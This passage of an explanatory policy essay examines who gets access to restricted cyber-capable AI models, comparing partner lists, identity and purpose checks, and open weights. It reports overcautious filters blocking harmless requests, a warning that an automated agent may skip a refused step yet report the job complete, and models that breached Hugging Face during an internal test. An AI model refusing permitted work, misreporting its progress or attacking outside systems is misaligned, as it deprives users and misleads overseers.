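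A person can rephrase a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may skip the step and report the job as complete.

These rates don't apply directly to current models, since all three models tested date from 2024. The researchers also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models are now strict by design, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that they "block most cyber work".

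This happens because classifiers sometimes miss attacks and sometimes block harmless requests. To let fewer attacks through, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Stack quoted Anthropic's admission of this in its report on the Hugging Face refusals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filters, and judges them almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

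Fortune (2026) reports a more reassuring figure from Anthropic: at least 95% of early Fable sessions ran without a switch to the weaker Opus model. But this figure covers all users, most of whom were probably not doing security work. If 3% of sessions had involved security, Anthropic could have switched every one of them to Opus and still reported 95%.

### Who lacks access

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the organisations joining Project Glasswing in June came from 15 countries and that Anthropic declined to name them. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's programme, which it began expanding to thousands of individuals in April, was much broader.

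Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of the defenders who Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced tools. The share with access is probably higher now that individuals can apply to Anthropic's verification programme. Before that, according to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a process that favoured those with the staff and contacts to lobby.

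Open-source maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals, though it doesn't cover developing exploits. However, a better model may not be what maintainers need most. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break down the cost of getting a flaw fixed:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing a fix + maintainers' review) ÷ number of real flaws

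Suppose the four stages cost $50, $150, $300 and $500 for each real flaw. A model that made finding flaws free would cut the total only from $1,000 to $950. A better model could also reduce the other costs by raising fewer false alarms or drafting good patches, but someone would still have to review the changes.

Anthropic has offered open-source projects help without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, and free scans for projects followed in October. The credits pay for using Claude, but projects are mostly short of maintainers' time.

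In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that language models work best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, so Mythos would probably be weaker on power-plant controls, medical devices or a regional bank's custom software. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for this by guiding the model. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for engineers with the same specialised knowledge, which fifty large companies could not supply.

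Glasswing has since admitted some operators of such systems. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that provides engineers as well as models to operators of critical infrastructure, and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The harm from exclusion may be smaller than Schneier and Lie feared, because Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Operators can fix some of these failings, such as default passwords, without access to Mythos.

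Smaller security firms face more paperwork than established ones. According to Anthropic, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent report, work contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone can't meet these conditions. By default, approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm must apply again before using the model for clients. These rules also affect small businesses that have no security staff and depend on such firms.

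State and local governments in the United States received separate help, but StateScoop reports that their credits were for Anthropic's public models, not Mythos.

Organisations outside the United States have also had to wait for access. After the June shutdown, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to US organisations first. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted US organisations until October. Foreign organisations can now apply, but Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

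Admission doesn't guarantee continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Even a clerical mistake can interrupt work, because a company that exceeds its user limit for Red Team Access in Anthropic's developer console loses access for all its teams until it removes someone.

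### Schneier's objection and the replies

Schneier and Lie's main objection was that Anthropic, a private company, was making "unilateral decisions about which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". If it overlooked a flaw in the software of a hospital or power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in those decisions. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that it made sense to start with the largest vendors. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but not for Mythos to be freely available.

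Staged access is a good way to decide who gets a model first. Mozilla's repairs protected everyone who installed the new version of Firefox, including hospitals that had never applied for access to a model. Giving one browser maker early access can therefore help more people than giving it to thousands of offices. But this doesn't protect a factory's control software if the vendor is outside the programme.

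It is a poorer answer to the question of who should decide. Anthropic now publishes its entry criteria, which is better than an unexplained partner list. But it still decides who gets access, and its published guidance offers rejected applicants only the option to reapply after seven days. Involving the US government in the highest tier gives Americans some indirect say, but people elsewhere have none. An independent appeals process and published admission figures would address more of the objection without slowing the first repairs.

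The same concern underlies the case for open weights as a defensive resource. Pesoli and colleagues argue that relying on a few providers puts defenders' costs, access, ability to audit models, and strategic independence at risk. After the breach, Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them, but its own experience supports the point, since nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 during the investigation.

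Open weights also give attackers a model that nobody can withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski, who favour open weights as insurance, note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when government testers asked. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if they eventually make defensive testing available to more people. They find that ethical traditions disagree about release, with approaches that build human values into a technology's design favouring limits on its use and computer security's tradition of public disclosure favouring openness.

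Hugging Face gave attackers nothing by using GLM-5.2, which they could already download. This case is therefore a strong argument for defenders to keep a copy of an existing open-weight model, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of a more powerful model, which would give attackers something new.

Supporters of hosted models reply that a developer can monitor them and stop misuse. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes disrupting hacking operations in which suspected state-backed groups and criminals used Claude. It could not have stopped them this way if they had been running a downloaded model. But the report can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

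Hosting a model also doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice an attack in time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own models had breached Hugging Face. The attack happened during an internal test, and OpenAI may watch customers more closely, but the models ran on its own systems throughout.

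### Comparing the designs

A developer can choose partners itself, check who applicants are, check what they intend to do, or release a model more widely after a set time. Anthropic's current programme checks both applicants' identity and their purpose.

| Design | Attackers it stops | Attackers who may get through | Defenders it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner list | Almost all outsiders | Thieves of a partner's account, dishonest employees | Organisations the developer selects |
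| Identity checks | People who won't risk being traced, users already banned | Criminals with stolen identities or willing accomplices | Anyone with acceptable documents, including volunteers |
| Checks by purpose | Applicants with no plausible professional need | Convincing front companies, corrupt professionals | Teams that can document their work |
| Timed wider release | Everyone outside the first group, until the date | After the date, anyone who can bypass the remaining safeguards | First the selected group, later the public |

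Identity checks are easier for the volunteer who maintains an important library, because a passport is easier to produce than a record of professional testing, but they don't establish what the volunteer will do with the model. Purpose checks make deception more expensive, since a criminal group has to build a firm with staff, certificates and clients. These requirements would discourage many opportunists, but they also exclude honest newcomers and probably wouldn't deter an intelligence service, which can afford to maintain a front company for years.

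Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without access to the model. Since August, its business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This reaches companies that might not pass the checks for Red Team Access. It doesn't help a hospital that has no source code for its medical devices. A list of flaws could also still help an attacker who passed off someone else's code as their own.

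A timed release limits how long defenders are excluded, but the date has to account for when comparable models become available elsewhere. Anthropic widened access in stages without announcing a date at the start. Individuals could first apply for a Mythos-class model on 6 October, six months after the first Glasswing partners got access and about five weeks after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. During those five weeks, independent researchers could probably download a model comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but could not yet apply to Anthropic for one. OpenAI partly filled this gap, since verified individuals could already use GPT‑5.5 to write exploits. Once attackers have an equivalent free model, continued restriction mainly affects defenders who can't run that model themselves or whose employers won't allow it.

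A fixed partner list would have helped Hugging Face during its breach only if a developer had already selected the company. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of incident response, but the usual two-day review would have taken about half as long as the intrusion. Responders therefore need approval before an incident, and the model may still refuse some of their requests afterwards. They must also let Anthropic retain their data, which is a serious drawback when the evidence contains working passwords. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep that data in cloud storage they control.
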